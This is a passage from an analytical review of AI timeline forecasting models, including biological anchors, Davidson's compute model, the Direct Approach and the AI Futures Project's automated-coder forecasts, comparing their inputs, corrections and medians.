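| Weighted average of judgments | 57% | 2045 | |

Davidson also built the earlier semi-informative priors model, in which he ignored how AI works and treated AI research since 1956 as a run of failed attempts. After n failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. The first attempt's chance is then one half, which is far too high for AI, so Davidson used variants with a lower starting point. The phase-transitions model extrapolates from how often the world economy has jumped to a faster mode of growth, and the insights-based model from the rate of major discoveries since 1945. Whole brain emulation means simulating a scanned human brain, so its date is for a different technology.

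Davidson has thus produced one median after 2100 and another around 2040. He can hold both without contradiction because the first model is meant for someone who knows little more than how long people have been trying, while the second adds detailed assumptions about compute. The gap of sixty-odd years comes from the models' structure and from what each leaves out, so no swap of growth rates would remove it.

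The models' combined date of 2089 is close to meaningless. None of the five models has a median within twenty years of it. It falls between biological anchors, which has most of its probability in this century, and models that have most of theirs in later centuries. Staff members also weighted the models very differently. One gave biological anchors 0.83, while another gave it 0.42 and the semi-informative priors 0.50. Epoch warned that the combined dates depend on the weights and even more on the method of averaging. It averaged probabilities for the models and odds for the judgmental forecasts, so the gap between their combined dates, 2089 and 2045, is partly due to the different methods.

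The forecasters predicted dates for different events. Samotsvety's members forecast when a system would pass a demanding Turing test, in which the judge tries hard to tell the system from a very capable human who has access to experts. Of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, 17% replied. Some forecasts gave only one or two points, and Epoch fitted a curve to fill in the rest.

One reader praised the review but wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. The review contains much of the information needed to judge this, and the ten rows in its table represent far fewer than ten independent opinions. Cotra appears twice, since her 2022 forecast comes from the same model as the first row. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in forming his view. Samotsvety's dates had recently become much earlier, and Epoch thought a major reason was that Samotsvety's members had moved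 away from models such as the semi-informative priors and towards ones like Cotra's. Open Philanthropy had published both of the models that staff trusted most, which together received 78% of the weight.

### The tournament's inputs in the Direct Approach

In May 2023 Epoch released another model, the Direct Approach. It has the same general form as biological anchors but bases the compute requirement on scaling laws instead of brains. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing language models, for how their errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows. Extending the formula gives an estimate of how much compute a model would need for its output over long stretches of work to be hard to tell from a person's. This avoids guesses about biology but requires extrapolating far beyond any system trained by then. With Epoch's default inputs, the median forecast was 2036.

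By then, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, had collected forecasts that could serve as inputs. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month exercise with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about a third of whom specialised in neither AI nor existential risk. Rose Hadshar and FRI compared the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's inputs. They also put the forecasts into the Direct Approach, replacing three numbers and keeping Epoch's values for everything else, including the compute requirement.

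| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Algorithmic progress, powers of ten a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| **Results** | | | |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
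| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Swapping three inputs moved the median by 29 years for the superforecasters and 16 years for the experts. Growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. That order is slightly surprising, because Epoch and the superforecasters differ more on algorithms (about 0.29 powers of ten a year at the middle of each range) than on spending growth (about 0.17). Presumably the model limits how far algorithms can improve, or doesn't count all of the improvement towards the milestone. Current spending can't have mattered much, since the experts had the same figure as Epoch.

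The tournament teams had reasons for expecting slow growth. Some noted that the most expensive training runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that money was getting tighter at companies such as Meta and Google, and that text for training language models was running short. But others thought strong competition between rich companies would push spending up. On algorithms, teams argued that very rapid improvement usually slows down and that nobody was submitting new entries to the public efficiency leaderboard.

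That leaderboard hints at a problem with the swap. The Direct Approach needs a rate of improvement for language and vision algorithms in general, but the tournament asked how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet at classifying images, the measure Cotra used. The compute required had historically fallen by about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, so the top of the experts' range equals the old trend and the superforecasters' whole range is below it. Forecasters who expected image classification to stall because it was already good enough may have expected faster progress elsewhere, but the model treats their forecasts as applying to algorithms in general.

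The ranges aren't strictly comparable either. Epoch's are 80% intervals, while FRI built the tournament's ranges from the median forecaster's 5th and 95th percentiles. FRI also calculated spending growth from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so that figure is an average over 26 years. Hadshar's tables also give a second version of Epoch's range for algorithmic progress, 0.35 to 0.75. Results vary from run to run, so each date is an average of five runs, and FRI discarded three odd results out of roughly fifty. FRI also points out that Epoch had access to research that didn't exist when the tournament closed in October 2022. None of this is likely to explain the 29-year gap, but the exact dates deserve little confidence.

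Both groups of forecasters gave transformative AI by 2070 a much lower probability than the model produces from their own inputs. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the probability at 3.75% and the experts put it at 16%. The survey defined transformative AI by a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Using the superforecasters' inputs lowers the model's probability from 76% to 53%, which is still 49 points above their own answer. Using the experts' inputs lowers it by 11 points to 65%, which is also 49 points above theirs.

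Most of the disagreement therefore lay outside the three inputs. The superforecasters may have thought that the milestone needs far more compute than Epoch assumed, or that compute alone would not produce it. Or they may have accepted that AI would become that capable but doubted that the economy would then grow by 15% a year. Swapping the inputs can't distinguish these explanations, because FRI had no comparable forecasts of how much compute the milestone needs, and the model has no separate step between capability and growth.

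### Davidson's inputs against data

In 2025 Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch's measurements of what had happened. Davidson had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch found that developers were using four to five times as much computation each year to train AI systems and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient, which makes about 12-fold. Crox also changed the requirement. The dates for full automation of the economy were:

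| | Requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Changing only the growth rates brings the date forward by five or six years, and changing only the requirement brings it forward by eight. Making both changes brings it forward by eleven or twelve years, which is less than the sum because the same reduction in the requirement saves fewer years when growth is faster.

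The table also shows how much Davidson's feedback matters. Crox estimated that the best systems had reached about 10^27 effective FLOP by the end of 2024. Steady growth from there at Davidson's rates, with no help from AI and no surge of investment, would reach the original requirement around 2047. With both of Crox's changes, it would reach the lower requirement in late 2029. The full model gets there seven years sooner than steady growth would in the first case, but only about one year sooner in the second. The feedback that distinguishes Davidson's model from Cotra's therefore hardly affects the date if compute is growing 12-fold a year, though it still affects how abrupt the final stage is.

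Alexander used Crox's work to explain why the biological anchors forecast now looks about twenty years too late. His table has slightly different totals, with computation growing 3.6-fold a year and effective compute 10.7-fold. He thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. They were also badly wrong about algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year and Epoch measured at 200%.

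The largest error in Davidson's model was in algorithms, but its growth rate for computation was also too low. If his total was 2.5-fold and algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, computation was growing about 1.9-fold in his model, compared with 3.6-fold in Alexander's table. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little under 60% of the shortfall and computation for the rest.

Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress because she relied on research that measured it by the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and most of the gains had already happened. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies by a factor of about ten, depending on whether it is measured on an easy task or a hard one. Cotra then lowered the figure, when even the original 70% a year was far too slow. Alexander defends her by saying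 that there was hardly any other research to use, which is fair, though she could have given the number a much wider range.

The tournament's inputs had the same weakness. A threefold gain a year is about 0.48 powers of ten, more than twice the top of either group's range and near the middle of Epoch's. All the spending forecasts were too low. According to Crox, companies spend about 2.5 times as much each year, or 150% growth, while even Epoch's range stopped at 91.4%. The tournament's averages run to 2050 and could in principle still come true if spending levels off soon, but they described the first few years poorly.

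So much of this family of models shared the error. Cotra and Davidson used the same low rate of algorithmic progress, and Alexander says that most of Crox's criticisms of Davidson's model also apply to Cotra's. The tournament forecasters, who were supposed to be an outside check, worked from the same AlexNet figures. Biological anchors, Davidson's model and the superforecasters' version of the Direct Approach gave medians from 2040 to 2065. All three were late partly for the same reason, which a reader who took them as a range might have missed. The Direct Approach with Epoch's own inputs avoided the algorithmic error because Epoch had newer research, and its median of 2036 was the earliest of the group.

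Epoch's measurement also has weaknesses. It relies on few data points from different tests, and better training data is hard to separate from better algorithms. Some tricks that reduce the compute needed to train one model may not carry over to the next. Crox allowed for this in a conservative scenario, which assumed that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the FLOP gap is wider and hardware progress slows sharply. That scenario gave full automation around 2036, compared with 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario and the end of 2026 in his aggressive one. He built all three in a spreadsheet that left out most of the feedback, so they aren't direct outputs of Davidson's model.

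### Whether the compute requirement was wrong too

Crox's second change has much weaker support than his first, because nobody has measured the requirement. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, based partly on METR tests in which they did about as well as human researchers given roughly four hours. He admits that this percentage is hard to ground in data, and gives a range of 1% to 10%. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more compute it would take to get from 2.5% to 100%.

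The date isn't very sensitive to that guess. Starting from 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement from 2 × 10^32 to about 5 × 10^32, which delays the date by less than half a year at 12-fold growth. The size of the gap matters more. In the conservative scenario the requirement is 10^35, which would delay the date by two and a half years at the same growth and by much longer if growth slows. Crox updated AI's current position on the curve but kept Davidson's estimate of the gap, which Davidson pieced together from seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour varies with brain size.

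Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors have held up reasonably well. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong. Its main example is the evolution anchor, for which Cotra counted the computation in all animal nervous systems during our evolution. More than 90% of that total belongs to nematodes, tiny worms whose thinking can hardly have affected how humans evolved. Alexander answers that the very high and very low anchors cancel out. He says the most plausible one, a human brain that handles tasks lasting hours to days, is near the average, and removing the others barely changes the date.

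According to the reply, this isn't reassuring, because a method that can produce a meaningless anchor gives no reason to trust the others. That is too strong, since the anchors come from separate arguments and one bad anchor doesn't refute the rest. But the extreme anchors cancel out only by luck, and although this protects the median, they still widen the spread. At least one end has already failed, since GPT-4 used roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the low end of the lifetime anchor, and did not transform the economy.

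The reply also argues that the source of progress has changed. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and Cotra's calculation has no term for this extra computation. One commenter objects that it soon costs more than hiring a person, so training still determines the long-run pace of progress. GATE does include a trade-off between training and running a system, but Greenblatt complained that he couldn't tell whether it affected the results.

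Crox's table gives the critics some support, since changing the compute requirement moved the forecast date further than changing the growth rates did. It can't show that they are right, because his lower requirement is also an estimate, which nobody can check until AI has automated much more work. According to the LessWrong reply, Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute AGI would need when he used it.

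## The AI Futures models: several forecasters using one structure

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project work from trends in what AI systems can already do, and have mostly stopped using the brain as a guide to how much effective compute AI needs. Several of them enter their own numbers into the same equations, so any gap between the dates they get must come from their inputs. This makes their forecasts easier to analyze than those in the previous section.

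### The forecast published with *AI 2027*

The project released its first forecast of this kind, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), in April 2025 alongside the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder (SC). With an SC, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would do coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. This definition is more demanding than that of the later model's Automated Coder (AC), so SC dates and AC dates aren't interchangeable.

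One of the forecasters' two methods, the time-horizon extension, starts from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had measured at 15 minutes, and counts how many doublings separate it from the horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need. It adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. Finally, it speeds up the whole path to account for AI helping with AI research.

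The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering tasks. The forecaster estimates when AI will score as well as the best humans, then how long it will take to cross seven gaps between the test and real work.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied inputs for both methods, while professional forecasters from FutureSearch supplied them only for benchmarks and gaps. Everyone then gave an overall judgment that accounted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The table gives their median arrival years for an SC, with 80% ranges.

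| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Most of the spread between forecasts came from the forecasters' different inputs. Switching methods moved Lifland's median by 16 months, from August 2027 to December 2028, and left Jurkovic's in the same year. Within the benchmarks-and-gaps method, medians differed by up to five years between forecasters. The forecasters then added a year or two to each forecast, based on their judgment of factors outside the models.

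The gaps help explain the five years. Each forecaster estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to cross each gap.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
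| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the simulation draws every gap from a wide range and medians of such ranges don't simply add up. FutureSearch had the latest date but the smallest figure for longer tasks. Its date was later because it allowed 62 months for everything else, compared with Lifland's 24.5 and Jurkovic's 16.6, not because it doubted the time-horizon trend. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, likewise attributes FutureSearch's later date to a different view of what it would take to build such a system.

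The forecasters differed most over how hard it would be for AI systems to work without ready feedback, a question no existing benchmark could settle. On RE-Bench, AI agents can check their score at any time, and did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. FutureSearch thought that systems that had learned this way would find real work much harder, because it involves many colleagues whose goals are vague and keep changing. Lifland and Jurkovic also recognized the problem, but expected that a system able to handle very long tasks would already have solved most of it.

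### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

In the time-horizon extension, Lifland and Jurkovic both forecast 2027, although their required horizons differed by a factor of eighty. Jurkovic thought an SC would need an 80% horizon of about a month and a half, noting that METR's human testers themselves only reached about 90 minutes. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real coding work measured against the best humans, but he raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale, mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its testers weren't the best in their fields.

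Most of their other inputs were the same. Both started from 15 minutes and used a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. They also held similar views on whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking 4.5 months, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

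The second possibility is superexponential growth, and it has a peculiar consequence. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

With D = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This stays below 45 however large n is, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the trend passes every finite horizon by December 2028.

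The next table shows the months needed from March 2025 under each shape, without counting any help from AI research. A year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 | 72 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 | 365 |

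With steady doublings, the two forecasters' requirements are met 28 months apart. With shrinking doublings, the gap is eight months, and raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years adds only four more months. The timing in these runs depends mainly on the first doubling time and the 10% shrinkage, and hardly at all on the required horizon, which the two forecasters disagreed about most. The limit would be 90 months if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, and 30 months if each were 15% shorter.

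Lifland and Jurkovic took superexponential growth seriously for two main reasons. The recent doublings in METR's data had been faster, though there were few of them. And for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the later step would take about 63% as long as the earlier one. They offered no measurement that supports 63% over, say, 80%.

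### titotal's critique, and the corrections

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist called titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. One of the main objections was to the superexponential curve, which reaches an infinite horizon by a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A system that began with a horizon of one nanosecond, and needed one of a trillion years, would still arrive before 2030. One reader made a similar change in the simulation, replacing the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035, because about half of the runs don't use shrinking doublings, but that is a small shift for such an extreme change.

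titotal also objected to the way the model credits AI with speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic applied this speed-up to every run, so even their "exponential" runs accelerated. Running the equation backwards gave a research pace of about 0.6 in 2022, against 1.1 at the start of the simulation. That is far more than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic himself thought AI tools had added.

The most damaging criticism was that METR had too little data to support one forecast over a very different one. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the eleven data points METR had at the time, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite horizon, while the other gives a horizon of a few months. A forecaster who prefers one curve therefore has to argue for it on other grounds, and the written arguments were thin.

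The benchmarks and gaps model depends much less on the shape of the trend, though Lifland gave it more weight for other reasons. But titotal found that the code never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which takes up a good part of the write-up. It used the forecasters' own ranges for when AI would match the best humans. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed his range, although the curve predicted 2026 and his range extended to 2031.

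The project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, concedes important limitations and a few outright errors, but defends the exercise by arguing that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. With Lifland's inputs, fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029.

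Lifland had made many of the fixes in May 2025, after hearing from Johnson. They moved the time-horizon median by 18 months, to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps median by 15 months, to March 2030. His estimates of what each change did are accurate to a month or two:

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as it advances | 13 months later | 8 months later |
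| Shrinking doublings become more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New projections for staff and compute | no change | 6 months later |

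The remaining nine months, from February to November 2029, match the effect of the coding bug mentioned in the first section. For example, if AI speeds up progress 1.1-fold today and 8.5-fold when the SC arrives, Lifland and Jurkovic meant the speed-up halfway there to be 1.87-fold, but the code produced 3.06-fold.

The largest corrections concerned how much AI speeds up research. The shrinking doubling times that titotal had criticized at length accounted for only about six of the 27 months. Lifland kept them, but now lets the shrinking begin partway through a run, with a probability that rises with the horizon. titotal calculated that about 90% of runs would still end up superexponential, so the change does little to answer the complaint about evidence. Lifland had put his own overall median at 2030, later than either method originally gave, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. The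 corrected methods gave almost the same date.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single forecasting model. The part that forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive works roughly as follows.

1. The forecaster projects how much compute and how many researchers the leading AI company will have. Growth in both may slow as chips, money and recruits run short.
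2. The model calculates effective compute for each year.
3. A curve relates METR's 80% time horizon to effective compute. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an AC would need, and the curve gives the effective compute at which AI reaches it.
4. On the way there, AI automates more and more of the company's coding, so researchers can carry out experiments faster. They still need compute to run the experiments, which limits the benefit.
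5. The extra research raises software efficiency, though each further gain takes more research than the last. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, and the calculation returns to step 2.

The third step serves the same purpose as Cotra's R, but it is based on a coding trend instead of the brain. It also ties the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the horizon doubles more slowly if chip supply falters.

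After the AC, the model tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher when its taste matches that of the best human researcher. How fast AI can improve itself from there again depends on whether each doubling is shorter than the last. In the 2025 forecast for this stage, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first. In the new model with Lifland's median inputs, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, and there would be no such explosion. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of the runs.

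With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon method gave an SC in January 2027 if doublings shrink and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model gives December 2031. The project breaks down the five years between the first and last of these dates approximately:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Partly automated research helps less | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
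| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as people | 1 year |

The first and last rows are changes to the model's structure, and they account for three of the five years added to the forecast. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In the new one, the boost fades as good ideas become harder to find. Only about 0.6 years came from disappointing progress, with 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs implied. But someone who followed only the published dates through 2025 could easily have concluded that AI was falling behind expectations.

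These dates come from a single run with every input set to its median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that the median date across many runs can differ, as it did for Davidson's model.

### Two forecasters with the same equations

In December 2025, the model gave a median AC date of 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs and late 2030 with Lifland's, using the same equations. Just before their next revision, both forecasters used a doubling time of 5.5 months. If they were already using that value in December, the doubling time can't have caused the difference.

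Changing one of Kokotajlo's own inputs moved his AC date further than switching to Lifland's inputs did. When he replaced the superexponential trend with steady doublings and changed nothing else, the date moved five years later, to 2034. Faster steady doublings, about one every four months, gave 2030. He wasn't sure whether the recent speed-up was the start of a superexponential trend or a temporary effect of companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they can't keep doing at that pace. He leaned towards the temporary explanation.

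Kokotajlo and Lifland then each chose a later date than the model's. Kokotajlo added a year out of caution, giving 2030, though he admitted that his intuition favored an earlier date and that he couldn't quite believe the AC was more than five years off. Lifland added a year and a half, giving mid-2032. Their medians were a little over two years apart, but their spreads differed much more. Lifland gave a 10% chance of no AC by 2085, while Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, even though AGI is the harder milestone.

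By January 2026 Lifland had moved his forecast to early 2032, close to the 2032 date that the benchmarks and gaps model had given with FutureSearch's inputs. FutureSearch later observed that its co-authors had drifted towards its date over 2025. But Lifland and FutureSearch had different reasons for their dates. FutureSearch had expected long delays between AI passing a benchmark and doing real work, while Lifland had come to think that AI helps research less before it can code on its own. Their forecasts were also for slightly different milestones, since Lifland's date was for an AC and FutureSearch's was for an SC.

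### The April 2026 revision

The convergence ended three months later, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. These changes are measured from the January 2026 forecasts, which were already slightly earlier than December's.

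They left the equations alone and changed the following inputs:

- They switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, whose trend is faster than the old one's.
- They added three new systems: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that an AC needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

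They don't say how many months each change was worth, but a rough estimate is possible. If the wait for the AC consisted entirely of horizon doublings, Kokotajlo's new doubling time would shorten his wait of a little under four years by 27%, or about one year. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which is another six months at the new pace, or less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Together these come to about the year and a half by which he moved his forecast.

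For Lifland, the same calculation shortens a wait of about six years by 18%, or 1.1 years. His forecast moved by more than that although he didn't change his requirement, so the new data presumably account for the rest. The doubling time therefore explains most of the change in both forecasts. It is also the least stable input, since part of its change came from METR revising its own test and part from a handful of new systems.

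Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon from three years to one. Both figures are guesses about what coding at an AI company involves, which METR hasn't measured. Being impressed by a new system is a reason to think AI is more advanced, but a less obvious reason to lower the requirement, unless the system did more useful work than he expected from its measured horizon. That may be what he meant, and he could be right, but the same system then counted twice towards the earlier date, by raising the trend and by lowering the requirement.

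The team also cited evidence from outside the model. Annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies were also still predicting automated research sooner than the team did, though the team gave this little weight.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the team was dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They add that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions. A year earlier, titotal had made much the same complaint.

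They therefore added two other ways of setting the effective compute that an AC requires, one based on coding uplift and one on the revenue of AI companies. Each forecaster gives weights to the three methods, and the model combines them. The team likes uplift best, and it also published a simplified version with only three inputs. The simplified version assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

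T = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)),

where U_now is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift at which AI counts as an AC, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are 2, 20 and 5 months. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

This deals well with one weakness of time horizons. Forecasters' estimates of the horizon an SC needs differed by a factor of 80, whereas replacing Kokotajlo's 20-fold uplift for an AC with the full model's 32-fold uplift would delay his date by less than four months. But much of the uncertainty has moved from the end of the trend to its beginning, because nobody knows today's uplift precisely. A METR study found that AI sped developers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff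 surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

Kokotajlo's 2 is a compromise between these. Keeping his other two inputs and changing only this one gives:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR study, low end) | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (METR study, high end) | 6.6 | May 2029 |
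| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic survey) | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is just as uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team thought this was too fast to be typical, because the newest system in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above the long-run trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the level more than the doubling time. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

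In August, his overall median for the AC was November 2027, six months earlier than the simplified version gives. The median of Brendan Halstead, the third member of the team, was January 2029. The table shows how the other two forecasters' medians have changed since the model appeared.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
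| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved about two and a half years earlier in eight months, and the gap between them stayed at a little over two years. The new evidence changed both forecasts but did not settle what Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about. Their disagreement is now larger in proportion to the time left. In April, Kokotajlo expected to wait about 27 months and Lifland about 51. In August, they expected to wait about 15 and 41 months. The team described its August dates as only slightly earlier, which is accurate for the dates themselves but understates how much closer Kokotajlo thinks the milestone is.

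The forecasters' ranges still differ widely. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that the AC comes after April 2030, while Lifland gives a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070. All of these forecasts are conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible, which the team made explicit in August. A delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would therefore not show that any of the forecasts were wrong.

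### Whether the three methods are independent evidence

Lifland and colleagues were surprised that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the AC, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts are robust. The agreement is more encouraging if the methods are largely independent of each other.

The three methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that an AC requires. The growth of compute, the growth of software efficiency and the feedback from automated research are the same in all three. Similar dates therefore show at most that the methods give similar estimates of that requirement. If compute grows more slowly than the team projects, all three dates will be too early.

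The methods share some of their evidence. The uplift doubling time is 2 months in the raw surveys and 3.5 months after a correction that relies on a capability index. Ho and colleagues found that such an index closely follows the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the uplift method already uses some of the information it is supposed to check. A trend that estimates how much revenue rises with each ECI point has the same dependence. The indices, horizons, surveys and sales figures also respond to the same few systems, so an unusually good coding model raises all four within months.

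The forecasters can also adjust the thresholds. Nobody knows how much revenue an AC would bring in, and in December the project gave the lack of a clear threshold as a reason for not relying on revenue. A threshold that gives 2028 will seem reasonable to someone who already expects the AC in 2028, even if they don't intend to cheat. The agreement would have been more convincing if the forecasters had published the thresholds before calculating the dates.

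The methods have some separate sources of error. METR's long tasks could be unrepresentative of real work without affecting the surveys or the revenue figures, and Anthropic's employees could exaggerate without affecting METR's tests. The agreement between the methods is therefore modest evidence that a fault in one data source hasn't led the team to badly misjudge the requirement, but it is almost no evidence about the pace of progress.

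The methods could also diverge soon, because they make different predictions about the near future and either could come true without the other. With Kokotajlo's inputs to the simplified version, coding uplift should reach 3 by mid-January 2027 and 5 by mid-June. If the 80% time horizon doubles every four months, it should grow between five- and sixfold from August 2026 to mid-June 2027.

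## The METR time-horizon trend and the scenarios that depend on it

Checking that forecast in June 2027 will require a reliable measurement of time horizons, but by May 2026 METR's tests had become too easy to measure the strongest AI systems reliably. METR's trend still underlies much of what people say about AI timelines. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The British government and its AI Security Institute cite the trend in their planning scenarios for 2030. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the top score on it.

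The forecasts and scenarios that use the time-horizon trend all rely on one set of measurements by METR, an organization of about 30 people. When METR changes its tests, all of these forecasts and scenarios change at once.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

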